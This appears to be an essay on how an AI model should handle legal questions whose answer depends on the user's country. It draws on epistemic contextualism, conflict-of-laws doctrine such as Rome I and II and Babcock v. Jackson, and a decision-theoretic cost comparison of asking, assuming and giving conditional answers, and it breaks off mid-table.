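Relativism is a poor fit for law. Suppose Aroha moves to Sydney next year and Tom reminds her of what she said. The rule about withdrawing claims would require her to take it back, because it is untrue where she now lives. But nobody would expect her to, and she would say, "I meant in New Zealand." MacFarlane proposes relativism for claims about the future, what might be the case, who knows what and matters of taste, but not for law.

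Perry's account does better, but the place it picks out isn't always the speaker's own country. The topic of conversation determines the place, and the speaker's location is only the usual clue to the topic. If Tom had just said he was thinking of buying a still, the conversation would be about Sydney, and "This is legal" would be false.

The location of an assistant's data centre is irrelevant, so the place has to come from the user's question. When the user in Sydney asks for the drinking age and the assistant answers "21", one could say that the answer is about Australia, because the question was, and is therefore false. One could also say that the assistant meant the United States and gave a true answer to a question the user hadn't asked. The user is equally misled either way.

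As with the drinking age in Ohio, naming the place avoids the whole dispute, under every account in the table.

### The bank cases

An assistant can understand that a question is about the user's country and still be unsure which country that is. How sure must it be before it answers without qualification?

Everyday standards for knowledge seem to vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* cites an example from Hector-Neri Castañeda. What counts as knowing the date Columbus reached America may differ between a television quiz, a school essay and a debate with a Harvard historian who has evidence that Columbus arrived a day earlier.

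Keith DeRose's two bank cases, from 1992, are the best-known examples. The low-stakes case goes like this:

1. DeRose and his wife drive to the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay cheques, and see long queues.
2. Nothing much depends on depositing the money that day, so DeRose suggests coming back on Saturday.
3. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays.
4. DeRose replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago.

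The high-stakes case has the same queues and the same visit two weeks earlier. This time the couple have written a large and important cheque, which will bounce if their pay isn't in the account by Monday morning. DeRose's wife reminds him of this, adds that banks do change their hours, and asks whether he knows the bank will be open. He is as confident as before, but he admits that he doesn't know and goes in to make sure.

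Both replies seem reasonable and true, even though DeRose has the same evidence in each case and the bank will be open in each. According to *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards*, the argument needs a pair of cases in which the same relation to the facts is enough for knowledge in one but not in the other.

In Stewart Cohen's airport case, one person has the evidence and two others have something to lose. Mary and John overhear a passenger, Smith, say that he knows their flight stops in Chicago, because his itinerary lists the stop. Mary and John have to meet a very important business contact there. They point out that the itinerary could contain a misprint, agree that Smith doesn't really know, and go to ask the airline.

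DeRose and Cohen conclude that the standard for "knows" changes with the conversation, somewhat as the standard for "tall" differs between jockeys and basketball players. "Smith knows" can be true when Smith says it and false when Mary says it, without any change in Smith. Philosophers call this view epistemic contextualism.

Epistemic contextualism is a theory about the word "knows", so it does not explain why the drinking age varies between countries. The age varies because legislatures passed different laws, and it would vary even if "knows" had one fixed standard everywhere. Some critics think contextualism tells us little even about knowledge. *The dizzying turn of epistemic contextualism* quotes DeRose's own parody of this complaint, in which an opponent protests that contextualism is "just a theory about knowledge attributions". Contextualism might help an assistant decide when the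 evidence about a user's country is good enough.

### Lewis on what a speaker can ignore

The most detailed version of contextualism is by David Lewis. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, defines knowledge roughly as follows:

S knows that P if and only if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that we are properly ignoring.

He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Peter Unger. A surface is flat if it has no bumps except those we are properly ignoring. Without that exception, no table would be flat. "We" are the people in the conversation, so two groups with different concerns can disagree about whether S knows without either being wrong.

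In Lewis's demanding sense, evidence eliminates a possibility only if the subject's experience and memories would have been different in it. Suppose a user who writes in British English asks whether it's legal to record a phone call without telling the other person. This is generally legal in Britain if the recording is for the person's own use, but it is usually a crime in Germany. A Briton living in Berlin could have typed the same message, so the spelling doesn't eliminate the possibility that the user is in Berlin. The assistant can answer without qualification only if it can properly ignore that possibility.

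Lewis gives several rules for what people can and can't ignore. The last column applies them to the phone call.

| Rule | What Lewis proposes | The user's country |
|---|---|---|
| Actuality | Nobody can properly ignore what is actually the case | If the user is in Berlin, the assistant never knew they were in Britain, however good its clues |
| Belief | Nor can they ignore what they find, or should find, likely enough; with more at stake, a lower likelihood is enough | A small chance of Berlin matters more if the user is about to record someone |
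| Resemblance | If one possibility counts, so does another that is strikingly like it | If the user might be a Briton in Dublin, they might be a Briton in Berlin |
| Reliability | People can usually presume that perception, memory and testimony are working | If the user says "I'm in Leeds", the assistant can believe it |
| Conservatism | People can usually ignore what everyone around them ignores | On a Leeds council's website, the assistant can presume that questions are about England |
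| Attention | Nobody is ignoring a possibility that they are attending to | Once the user mentions Germany, Germany counts |

The rule of attention is the most controversial. Lewis included it to explain why sceptics are so persuasive. Once a sceptic suggests that a demon may be deceiving us, we are no longer ignoring that possibility, so we know almost nothing by the strict standard of that conversation. We regain our knowledge when we go back to ignoring the possibility.

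Lewis admits that some readers will object that a far-fetched possibility stays irrelevant however much someone talks about it, because people could still properly ignore it. He calls the result a standoff. The objectors' position seems the better guide for an assistant. If an assistant had to rule out every possibility that came up in a conversation, a user could force it to ask a clarifying question just by wondering aloud whether the law is different in Peru.

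Lewis himself thought the word "know" matters little when people have to act. He discusses jurors who hear a far-fetched defence, and says the questions that matter to them are how strongly to believe the defendant is guilty and whether to convict, not whether anyone can truly say that they know.

### Rival explanations

Other philosophers accept that DeRose behaves sensibly at the bank but explain it without supposing that the word "know" changes meaning. Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, argues that whether a person knows something depends partly on what that person has at stake. On his view, DeRose doesn't know in the high-stakes case because he has a lot to lose, and anyone who said that he did know would be wrong.

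The airport case is a problem for this view. Smith has nothing at stake in whether the plane stops in Chicago, so by Stanley's account he should know that it does, and Mary and John speak falsely when they deny that he knows. McKenna argues that a contextualist who ties the standard to practical interests can deal with such cases, because the standard then depends on the interests of the people talking. Stanley could reply that Mary and John are really asking whether Smith would know if he were in their position.

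This difficulty is especially serious for an assistant, which has the evidence but loses nothing if a user goes on trial for recording a call. On Stanley's view, the assistant needs to be cautious only if the user's stakes count as its own, perhaps because its job is to help the user. A contextualist doesn't need that assumption, because the user is part of the conversation.

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, also thinks that interests affect knowledge, but holds that people lose knowledge when the odds are long, rather than when the stakes are high. The odds are long when being wrong would do far more harm than being right would do good. For example, Weatherson knows what he had for breakfast, yet wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one. The odds can be long even in small matters, often where it is easy to check before acting. An assistant can usually find out the user's country by asking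 a four-word question, so on this view it often won't know the country even when little is at stake.

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, disputes an assumption behind Stanley's view, that knowing something is always enough to act on it. In Brown's example, a surgeon has examined a patient in the morning and will remove the diseased kidney in the afternoon. Before operating, she checks the notes. A student asks whether she doesn't even know which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, because a mistake would be so serious. The nurse's reply sounds natural. If it's true, higher stakes can require more checking without taking away a person's knowledge.

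Invariantists, who think that "knows" has one standard in every conversation, can also reply that DeRose knows in both cases but would be careless to tell his wife so when a bounced cheque is at stake. She would take it to mean that there was no need to go in.

DeRose argued against this in 2002. Many philosophers accept a norm of assertion under which people should flatly state only what they know. How much evidence people need to state something flatly varies with the situation. DeRose argued that if they need knowledge, the standard for knowledge must vary too.

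*How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist* finds an equivocation in this argument. Calling an assertion warranted can mean that it complies with the norm, or that it is reasonable to say, all things considered. An assertion can meet the first standard without meeting the second, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road obeys the law but may still be going too fast. The norm can therefore stay fixed while practical considerations affect how strictly people should apply it. Turri's *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism* instead lets the type of speech act vary. The same sentence can be an ordinary assertion in one conversation and something closer to a guarantee in another, and a guarantee needs better support.

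### Do ordinary speakers follow the bank cases?

DeRose predicted that his admission of ignorance in the high-stakes case would "seem true to almost everyone". Schaffer and Knobe, in *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed*, review a first round of experiments that cast doubt on this prediction. In one, each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman called Hannah. The versions varied in whether the stakes were low or high and whether another character mentioned that banks change their hours. Participants rated how far they agreed that Hannah knew the bank would be open. On average, participants in all four groups agreed that she did.

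Schaffer and Knobe suspected that a brief remark about opening hours was too dull to make anyone take the possibility of error seriously. In their version, Hannah's friend says her own brother once got into trouble because his bank had stopped opening on Saturdays, and asks Hannah to imagine finding the door locked. People who read this story tended to deny that Hannah knew the bank would be open, while people who read it without the friend's remarks tended to say that she did. This supports the part of contextualism that concerns mentioning a possible error, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of stakes.

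Another experiment asked about stakes more indirectly. Participants read about Peter, a student who has to check a short paper for typing errors. In one version, the paper is a rough draft and errors don't matter. In the other, Peter could lose a scholarship over a single error. Participants were asked how many times Peter would have to proofread the paper before he knew it had no errors. The median answer was 2 in the first version and 5 in the second.

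This result may not show that stakes affect knowledge, because the question contains the words "have to" and participants may have been thinking about how careful Peter ought to be. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer tested this by replacing "knows" with words such as "believes", and again got higher numbers when more was at stake. Nobody thinks that believing something takes more proofreading when a scholarship depends on it, so the experiment is probably weak evidence about "knows" in particular.

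In the original cases, the speaker sounds less confident when he says "I guess I don't know", and readers may deny that he knows simply because he seems to doubt it. DeRose stipulates that his confidence stays the same, but readers may overlook this. On balance, the experiments give some support to the idea that vivid possibilities of error affect what people call knowledge, but little to the idea that stakes alone do.

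### Does the lesson for assistants depend on contextualism?

The user who asked about recording phone calls might be curious because a television character has just done it, or might want evidence of a threat because their boss is about to ring. As in the bank example, the clues are the same in both cases. Suppose they suggest that the user is in Britain, with a real chance that the user is somewhere else. A flat "Yes" seems fine for the television viewer but reckless for the employee, who could be about to commit a crime if they are in Berlin.

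| View | Does the assistant know that the employee is in Britain? | Should it answer with a flat "Yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | Not by the standard of this conversation | No |
| Stanley | No, if the user's stakes count as its own | No |
| Weatherson | No, because a mistake costs far more than a question | No |
| Brown | Possibly | No, it should check first |
| One fixed standard for "knows", with caution in what people say | Possibly | No, the user could come to serious harm |

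The views differ in the middle column but agree in the last, so the lesson doesn't depend on contextualism. It assumes only that the seriousness of a possible mistake affects what a speaker should say without qualification. All of these philosophers can accept that, whatever they think about "knows".

A few positions would not support the lesson. One is that an assertion only needs to be true, so the flat "Yes" is fine whenever the user happens to be in Britain. But an assistant can't follow that rule, since it doesn't know where the user is. Another is that knowledge is always enough for a flat assertion, and that the standard for knowledge is low enough for British spelling to meet it. The surgeon's case is a good reason to reject that position.

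Contextualism does give different advice when someone raises a possibility without any evidence for it. If the television viewer adds, "I suppose it's different in some countries", an assistant that followed Lewis's rule of attention would have to treat every country as a live possibility. But the remark changes neither the harm a mistake would do nor the evidence about where the viewer is. A view based on stakes and evidence would therefore let the assistant answer for Britain much as before, which seems right. "My boss is German", however, is weak evidence about where the user works, so the assistant should take it into account.

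Lewis's account of elimination is useful even without his theory of "knows". Before relying on a clue, an assistant can consider whether the conversation would look the same if the user were somewhere else. British spelling doesn't rule out Berlin, however many examples there are, because a user there could write the same way. A saved chat about growing up in Leeds doesn't rule it out either. "I'm at home in Leeds" does, unless the user is lying.

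If the assistant doesn't know whether the employee can legally record the call, it can also change its claim and say that people in Britain may generally record their own calls for personal use, and that in Germany doing so is usually a crime. To assert this, it needs good evidence about the two countries' laws, but none about where the user is.

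## How do courts decide which law governs, and what can an assistant borrow?

When a case involves several countries, the judge has to choose which country's law applies to each disputed point, and sometimes it is a foreign law. An assistant that doesn't know where a user is can give both the British and the German rule, but a judge has to choose because one side has to win. Lawyers call the rules for this choice conflict of laws, or private international law, and they call the court that hears the case the forum.

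In Europe, two regulations contain the main rules for deciding which law governs ordinary civil disputes. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, covers most claims that don't arise from a contract, such as claims for injuries. Rome I, adopted in 2008, covers contracts.

In the United States, each state has its own rules for deciding which law governs. Many state courts rely on a Restatement, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and professors. The institute published its second Restatement on conflict of laws in 1971, and *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement* reproduces the main sections.

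### The procedure in order

A court traditionally works in four steps:

1. Classify the issue, for example as one about a contract, an injury, land or inheritance.
2. Find the connecting factor for that kind of issue.
3. Identify the law that this factor points to.
4. Apply that law, unless an exception prevents it.

Suppose Anna lives in Warsaw and works there for a Dutch company. The company sends her to Brussels for three months and dismisses her while she is there. Her contract doesn't specify a governing law, and she sues in the Netherlands. The Dutch judge classifies the dispute as one about an employment contract. Under Rome I, the connecting factor is the country where the employee habitually works, and a temporary posting doesn't change it. The judge therefore applies Polish law on dismissal. An assistant that relied on the location of Anna's phone would have chosen Belgian law,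 and one that relied on her employer's address would have chosen Dutch law.

A court that gets the first step wrong can apply the wrong law. After a car crash in Florida, a New York appeals court had to decide which state's law governed a dispute over an insurance policy issued in New York. According to the New York Appellate Digest's *Law of Contracts, Not Law of Torts, Applied to Conflict of Laws*, the court treated the dispute as one about the contract rather than the crash. So when someone asks an assistant, "I crashed in Florida, will my insurance pay?", Florida law may not be the law that governs.

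The exceptions in step 4 are deliberately narrow. Under both European regulations, a court can refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with its own country's public policy. Rome II mentions excessive punitive damages as a possible example. Courts also apply some of their own rules whatever law governs the rest of the case. And if a case is clearly much more closely connected with a country other than the one the usual factor points to, the court can often apply that other country's law.

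### The connecting factor changes with the issue

| Issue | Usual connecting factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for an injury | Where the injury happened, or where both sides live if they live in the same country | Rome II |
| A purchase from a business that sells to the consumer's country | Where the consumer lives | Rome I |
| Employment | Where the employee habitually works | Rome I |
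| Renting a home | Where the property is | Rome I |
| A contract between businesses | The parties' own choice of law | Rome I |
| Life insurance | The parties' choice from a short list, which includes the law of the policyholder's nationality | Rome I |
| Ownership of land | Where the land is | Second Restatement |
| Inheritance of movable property without a will | Where the person who died had their permanent home | Second Restatement |

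Most of these rules have exceptions. If a German rents a holiday flat in Spain from a German landlord for two months, German law governs the tenancy unless they choose another, because both of them live in Germany.

A contract's choice-of-law clause doesn't always decide which law applies either. Suppose a shopper in Poland buys shoes from an Irish website that targets Polish customers, and the terms choose Irish law. Under Rome I, the shopper keeps any protection in Polish law that a contract can't remove. Employees have a similar safeguard. An assistant that read the clause and answered only from Irish law could lead the shopper to give up a valid claim.

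The relevant country may also be one where a person used to live. Rome II uses the country where both sides lived when the damage occurred, and Rome I generally uses the place where someone lived when they made the contract. If a user has moved since then, an assistant that remembers only their current country will look to the wrong country's law, before it even considers which version applies. The Second Restatement leaves open whether a move after an accident should ever change the governing law, because too few courts had considered the question.

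### American factors and the unfinished Third Restatement

The Second Restatement gives American courts more to weigh. Under section 6, a court first follows its own state's statute on choice of law, if there is one. Otherwise, it considers seven factors, including the policies of the states involved, people's justified expectations, predictability, and how easily the court can find and apply the law.

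Section 145 covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as careless driving. For each issue, the court looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the people and events. It considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centred. Section 188 applies the same test to contracts in which the parties made no effective choice of law. The court then considers where the parties negotiated and made the contract, where they were to perform it, where its subject matter is located, and where they live or do business.

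A Third Restatement should replace many of these lists with firmer rules, but the American Law Institute hasn't finished it. Members approved the general sections on choice of law in 2022, much of the material on torts, property and contracts in 2023, and sections on procedure and marriage in 2025, according to the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws*. On 18 May 2026 they approved another draft on trusts, contracts, agency and business organisations, according to its *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026). Lawyers can already cite the approved drafts as the institute's current position, but courts don't have to follow them.

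### Babcock v. Jackson

*Babcock v. Jackson*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1963, did more than any other case to change American practice. Georgia Babcock and her friends Mr. and Mrs. William Jackson lived in Rochester, New York. In September 1960 they drove to Canada for the weekend in Mr. Jackson's car. In Ontario he apparently lost control and hit a stone wall, seriously injuring Babcock. Back in New York, she sued him for negligence.

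Ontario had a "guest statute", under which a driver wasn't liable for injuries to a passenger unless the driver carried passengers for payment as a business. New York had no such rule. The traditional American approach, set out in the first Restatement of 1934, applied the law of the place of injury to the whole claim, on the theory of vested rights, which held that only that law could create a right to compensation. The lower courts followed this approach and dismissed the claim.

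The New York Court of Appeals reversed the lower courts by five votes to two and let the claim proceed. The majority first narrowed the issue to whether a passenger could sue her host at all. If the issue had been whether Jackson had driven properly, the judges thought it would have been "almost unthinkable" to use any law but Ontario's.

The judges then reasoned that the Ontario statute was meant to stop passengers and drivers from colluding to cheat insurance companies, and that Ontario's legislators were concerned with Ontario drivers and their insurers. Jackson, however, kept his car in New York and had almost certainly insured it there. New York's legislature had also repeatedly refused to pass a guest statute. Ontario therefore had no reason to deny Babcock the compensation that New York had a strong reason to allow.

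The judges also thought that the rights between host and guest should stay the same throughout a trip instead of changing at each border. In a footnote, they noted that Quebec's courts had refused to apply the same Ontario statute to a crash involving Quebec residents, and that Canada's Supreme Court had upheld the refusal. It would have been odd for New York to give the statute more effect than a neighbouring province did, though the Canadian decision rested on a different rule.

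The table compares how several methods would treat the guest statute.

| Method | Reasoning | Can Babcock sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Place of injury | The crash happened in Ontario | No |
| New York Court of Appeals | New York has the greatest concern with this issue | Yes |
| Second Restatement | Ontario law is the starting point, but New York has the closer relationship to this issue | Yes |
| Rome II | Babcock and Jackson both live in New York | Yes |

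Counting contacts under section 145 would not have settled the case, because two contacts (the injury and the driving) were in Ontario and two (the parties' homes and their friendship) were in New York. A court has to decide which contacts matter to the issue. A European court using Rome II would have reached the same result simply because both parties lived in New York, without asking what the guest statute was for. It would still have taken Ontario's traffic rules into account when judging how Jackson drove.

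### Currie's interest analysis and false conflicts

Much of the reasoning in Babcock resembles the work of Brainerd Currie, a law professor who originated "governmental interest analysis", according to the encyclopedia entry *Currie, Brainerd*. Currie (1959), in *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws*, asked why a court ever refers to foreign law in the first place. He thought a court should normally use its own law, and should turn to another state's law only for a good reason. His method goes roughly as follows:

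1. Work out the purpose of each state's rule.
2. Decide whether applying the rule to these people would serve that purpose. If it would, the state has an interest in the case.
3. If only one state has an interest, apply its law.
4. If the forum and another state both have an interest, apply the forum's law.

Currie called the situation in step 3 a false conflict. In Babcock, the two laws gave opposite results, but only New York had an interest in the outcome, so there were no competing interests to weigh. Lawyers also use "false conflict" when all the candidate laws give the same result. This simpler kind is more useful to an assistant, which can recognise it by comparing answers, without working out why legislators passed a rule.

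Legislators' purposes can be hard to establish. The judges in Babcock relied on a survey in a Canadian law journal for the guest statute's purpose, and another court might have found a different one. The American Law Institute calls the details of Currie's method complex and contested, and doesn't try to follow them in its draft.

An assistant can borrow the idea of checking for a conflict first. Under the American Law Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022), a court starts by asking whether the relevant laws would produce different outcomes on the issue. If they wouldn't, it doesn't need to choose between them. The Second Restatement's commentary on contracts includes the same shortcut.

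A law is relevant only if it covers the facts. Suppose a company has its headquarters in state X, but some of its employees work entirely in state Y. X's overtime statute doesn't specify where it applies, and X's courts read it as covering only work inside X. If an employee in Y claims overtime under that statute, the two states' laws don't conflict, because X's statute doesn't cover the work, and Y's law governs. Carefully checking whom each law covers often eliminates a candidate before anyone has to compare results.

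### Splitting a case among several laws

In Babcock, Ontario law could govern how Jackson should have driven while New York law governed whether his passenger could sue. Lawyers call this dépeçage, from the French for cutting up. Rome I also lets the parties to a contract do this by choosing a law for only part of their agreement.

Splitting goes wrong when it separates rules that belong together. The American Law Institute gives an example with two states:

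- State X makes people liable for a certain kind of harm even if they weren't careless, but limits the damages.
- State Y requires carelessness and has no limit on damages.

State X holds people liable for injuries even when they weren't careless, but it introduced a limit on damages to balance that stricter liability. State Y requires fault and sets no limit. If one resident of Y injures another in X without being careless, the draft's usual factors would apply X's law to liability and Y's law to the limit on damages. The victim would then get unlimited damages from someone who wasn't at fault, which neither state allows. Under the draft, courts should therefore not split the case, and should normally apply X's law, which governs the conduct, to both points.

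### When the foreign law points somewhere else

Choosing a foreign law raises a further problem, because that country's own choice-of-law rules may point elsewhere. A French court faced this in the nineteenth century after a man named Forgo died in France without a will. He was born in Bavaria but had spent nearly all his life in France. French rules pointed to Bavarian law, under which his mother's relatives could inherit. Bavarian choice-of-law rules pointed back to France, because he had actually lived there. The court therefore applied French law, and the French state took the estate.

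Following such a reference is called renvoi. It can become circular, because a Bavarian court reasoning the same way could have sent the question back to Bavaria. With few exceptions, the European regulations avoid this by requiring courts to apply the foreign country's ordinary rules and ignore its choice-of-law rules.

The Second Restatement keeps a form of renvoi for land. To decide who owns land, a court applies the law that courts in the place where the land is located would apply, which is usually their own. This makes sense because those courts control what happens to the land. An assistant can ignore renvoi in most everyday questions, but should be careful when someone asks about inheriting property abroad.

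### When nobody proves the foreign law

A judge may have to apply a foreign law they have never studied, and countries differ in who must find out what it says. German judges have to establish foreign law themselves, whereas in England the parties normally have to raise and prove it. If neither side in an English case relies on foreign law, the judge generally applies English law, even where the choice-of-law rules would have selected a different law.

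Courts may not always apply the rules as written. When the European Union adopted Rome II, it asked for a later study of how far national courts apply foreign law in practice.

The English fallback looks a little like a model's habit of assuming American rules, but it has safeguards. The parties know which country's court they are in, they usually have lawyers, and either side can object. Someone who gets an unlabelled American answer from a chatbot may not know that it assumes American rules, and so may not think to object.

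### Unpredictability and bias towards the forum

Judge Van Voorhis, dissenting in Babcock, thought phrases such as "center of gravity" were catchwords too vague to define a rule of law. He imagined a crash with passengers from several states, some of which banned claims against the driver while others required proof of extreme carelessness. The old rule would treat all the passengers alike, but under the new approach each might have a different right to sue. Even the majority accepted that the old rule was certain, predictable and easy to apply.

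Some courts kept the traditional approach for that reason. Georgia's highest court complained in 2005 that the Second Restatement was "dominating the field while bewildering its users", and West Virginia's said "we still prefer a rule". These courts were in the minority. By early 2015, 42 American jurisdictions had abandoned the traditional approach for torts, and 24 of them followed the Second Restatement, according to figures the American Law Institute cites.

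New York itself moved back towards fixed rules. In *Neumeier v. Kuehner* (1972), a train in Ontario hit a car and killed its New York driver and his Ontario passenger. The court applied Ontario's guest statute this time, because the passenger had lived in Ontario and the accident happened there. It also set out rules for later cases, based on where the parties live and, if they live in different places, largely on where the accident happened.

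The other main complaint is that flexible methods let courts favour their own law. Van Voorhis accused the majority of trying to make New York's policies prevail over those of other states whenever New Yorkers were involved, and warned that other states could do the same. Currie openly prefers the forum's law in his fourth step, so a claimant who can sue in two places may be able to pick the law by picking the court. California courts try to reduce this bias by applying the law of the state whose policy would suffer more if its law were ignored, but this requires another difficult judgement.

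An assistant's developer faces the same trade-off between fixed rules and judgement. A fixed rule, such as using the place of work for every employment question, is easy to test and explain to users but will sometimes give a poor answer. Letting the model weigh everything may handle unusual cases better, but its answers are hard to predict. The European approach of a simple rule with a narrow exception seems the better starting point, especially if the assistant tells users which fact it relied on.

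### What an assistant can borrow

The most useful lesson is to identify the issue before the place, because the issue determines which fact the assistant needs to find or ask for. The assistant would help the woman in Chicago whose brother rents in Dublin more by asking where the flat is than by asking where she is.

Babcock suggests a rough way to work out which fact determines the governing law when no rule is at hand. Rules about conduct, such as speed limits, usually depend on where the person acts. Rules about the relationship between two people more often depend on where they both live or where their relationship is based. There are exceptions, such as tenancy law, which is about a relationship but usually depends on where the home is.

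An assistant doesn't need to know which place the user means if the answer is the same in every place they could plausibly mean. Suppose someone asks whether a blood alcohol level of 0.1% puts them over the limit for driving. That is over the standard limit in every US state, in Britain and throughout the EU, so the assistant can say yes without asking where they are. At 0.06% it would need to know, because that is under the standard limit in Ohio and over it in Germany.

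This shortcut works only if the assistant has the correct rule for each candidate place, and the CrossLex results showed that models can attach the right outcomes to the wrong legal systems. It also covers only the question asked. The driver at 0.1% is over the limit in all those places but would face different penalties, so the assistant would need the location to answer a question about a driving ban.

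When different laws govern different parts of a question, an assistant should answer each part separately. Suppose a man writes: "My wife and I live in Munich. I crashed our hire car on an Italian motorway at 140 km/h and she broke her arm. Was I speeding, and can she claim against me?" Italian law determines whether he was speeding, and it generally sets a limit of 130 km/h on motorways. German law governs her claim because, under Rome II, the law of the country where the couple both live applies instead of the law of the place of the accident. An assistant that applied one country's law to both parts would get one of them wrong. If it used German law, it might tell him that 140 was fine, as it is on much of Germany's motorway network.

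The assistant should also avoid combining rules from different countries into a set that no country has. If it combined one country's rule on liability without fault with another's unlimited damages, it would make the mistake that the American draft warns against. It could catch many such errors by checking whether the statute containing a favourable rule also sets a condition or limit on it.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

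A court can settle which law governs because it starts from the choice-of-law rules of its own state or country. Those rules vary, so courts in different places can choose different laws for the same case. If Babcock had sued in Ontario, she would almost certainly have lost, since the judges there would have applied their own guest statute. An assistant has no forum, so it can't justify defaulting to American law the way an English judge can justify defaulting to English law. If the likely courts would choose different laws, the assistant needs to tell the user that where they sue could change the result.

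Judges also decide after both sides have presented evidence, and they can make findings about disputed facts. An assistant usually has a few sentences from one side, which may leave out the connecting factor itself. But the user can often supply it in a few words, because most people know where they work or where their flat is.

A court also has to reach one result, because its judgment binds the people in the case. Nobody has to obey an assistant's reply, so the assistant can give answers for two countries and let the user pick the one that fits. This helps when the connecting factor is unknown, but the assistant has no authority to settle a dispute about which law governs, such as when a landlord insists to a tenant that another country's law applies.

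Courts mostly decide disputes about things that have already happened, whereas many users want to know what they must do next, and they may have to obey two countries' laws at once. Tax is one example, and both European regulations exclude it. An American who lives and works in Berlin can be subject to both countries' tax rules. She generally owes tax in Germany because she lives there, and usually has to file an American return as well because she is a citizen.

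## When should an assistant ask, assume, answer conditionally or decline?

An assistant that doesn't know where a user is can ask, state an assumption, give several answers or decline, but each option has a drawback for the user. A clarifying question takes time to answer, a list of answers for different countries takes time to read, and a wrong assumption can do much more harm than wasting time. Comparing these drawbacks shows roughly when each response is best.

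### What each response costs

Suppose someone writes in British English and asks, "Are supermarkets open on Sundays?" In Britain they are, but in Germany most are closed, and the user could be a Briton living in Berlin. The comparison needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the likeliest context (here Britain) is the right one;
- L, the loss if the user acts on an answer for the wrong context;
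- c, the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time and patience;
- d, the chance that the user notices a stated assumption that doesn't fit;
- b, the cost of reading each extra branch, meaning the answer for one more country;
- n, the number of branches.

It is easiest to use the burden of answering one clarifying question as the unit, so that c = 1. A loss of 10 is then as bad as having to answer ten questions, which might be about right for a wasted trip to a closed supermarket. A loss of 50 might suit a parking fine. For example, a driver can legally park facing oncoming traffic in daytime in Britain but can be fined for it in Germany.

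The table uses illustrative values for the rest: p = 0.7, d = 0.8, b = 0.75 and n = 3.

| Response | Expected cost | Supermarket (L = 10) | Parking (L = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | (1−p)L | 3 | 15 |
| Stated assumption | (1−p)[(1−d)L + dc] | 0.84 | 3.24 |
| Clarifying question | c | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional answer | b(n−1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A stated assumption is wrong with probability 1 − p. The user then either misses the mistake and suffers the loss L, or notices it and corrects the assistant, which takes about as much effort as answering a question. For the supermarket, the formula gives 0.3 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.84.

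So the assistant should state its assumption about the supermarket ("Yes, in Britain") and ask about the parking. The switch comes where the two costs are equal:

L* = c[1 − d(1−p)] ÷ [(1−p)(1−d)]

With these values, L* is 0.76 ÷ 0.06, or about 12.7. Many legal questions are far above that. An employee in Germany normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, while the British deadline is months long. Someone in Berlin who relied on the British deadline could lose a claim worth thousands of euros, which is far worse than having to answer one short question.

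Stating an assumption is better than making it silently whenever the loss from a wrong answer, L, is greater than the trouble of correcting the assistant, c. If p is the probability that the assumption is right and d is the probability that the user notices when a stated assumption is wrong, naming the country saves (1−p)d(L−c) on average and gives the reader only a few more words to read. If L is smaller than c, the user can ignore the mistake.

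The switching point depends heavily on p and d. The next table gives the loss above which asking beats stating an assumption.

| Chance the assumption is right | Half of users notice a mismatch | 80% notice | 95% notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 12.7 | 47.7 |
| 90% | 19 | 46 | 181 |

An assistant can do little to raise p except look for better clues, but it can raise d by writing more clearly. Readers are more likely to notice "In Britain, yes" at the start of an answer than a mention of the Sunday Trading Act in the fourth paragraph, especially if they have just moved and don't know which country's act that is. If clearer wording raised d from 0.5 to 0.95, an assistant that was 70% sure of the country could answer with a stated assumption even when the potential loss was eight times as large.

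The number of branches matters too. A conditional answer with only two branches has a penalty of 0.75, which is lower than the penalty for asking, however large the loss. With the other values unchanged, the assistant should then state an assumption for losses up to 8.5 and give both answers for larger losses. Each branch should cover a different answer rather than a different country, so if twenty countries share three rules, the assistant can group them into three branches.

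### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning a missing fact before acting. It equals the expected loss from the best choice without the fact, minus the expected loss from the best choice with it. If the user's reply always leads to the right answer, the second loss is zero. The value of asking is then the lowest expected loss among assuming, answering conditionally and declining, and a question is worthwhile if this value exceeds c, the loss from asking.

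For the supermarket question, the best alternative to asking is to state an assumption, which has an expected loss of 0.84, less than the loss of 1 from asking. For the parking question, the best alternative is a conditional answer, with an expected loss of 1.5, so asking reduces the loss by 0.5. Compared with the silent default, asking would seem to reduce it by 14. Asking looks much more valuable when the only alternative is a hidden guess, and an assistant that already labels its answers well has less to gain from it.

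A clarifying question is useless if the assistant can get the fact another way, for example from a system prompt for a product that serves tenants in Scotland. It may also be useless if the assistant asks for the wrong fact. When a woman in Chicago asks about her brother's tenancy, asking where she is may not help, because the answer depends on where he rents.

An assistant has more reason to ask early when one reply will help it answer several questions. Suppose a user who is moving house has five questions, including ones about the deposit and the notice period. If the assistant asks once where the flat is, the burden of asking falls to 0.2 per answer. Asking is then better than stating an assumption, even when each question is as minor as the one about supermarkets.

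### When the user can't reply, or the branches agree

Some users can't answer a clarifying question. A housing charity may have an assistant write a leaflet that tenants will read next month, or a program may send a request at night and pass the reply to other software. A reader who notices that the assumed country is wrong can't correct the assistant either and has to look elsewhere. Let s be the penalty for having to look elsewhere, and suppose it is 5.

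| Response when nobody can reply | Expected cost | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | (1−p)L | 3 | 15 |
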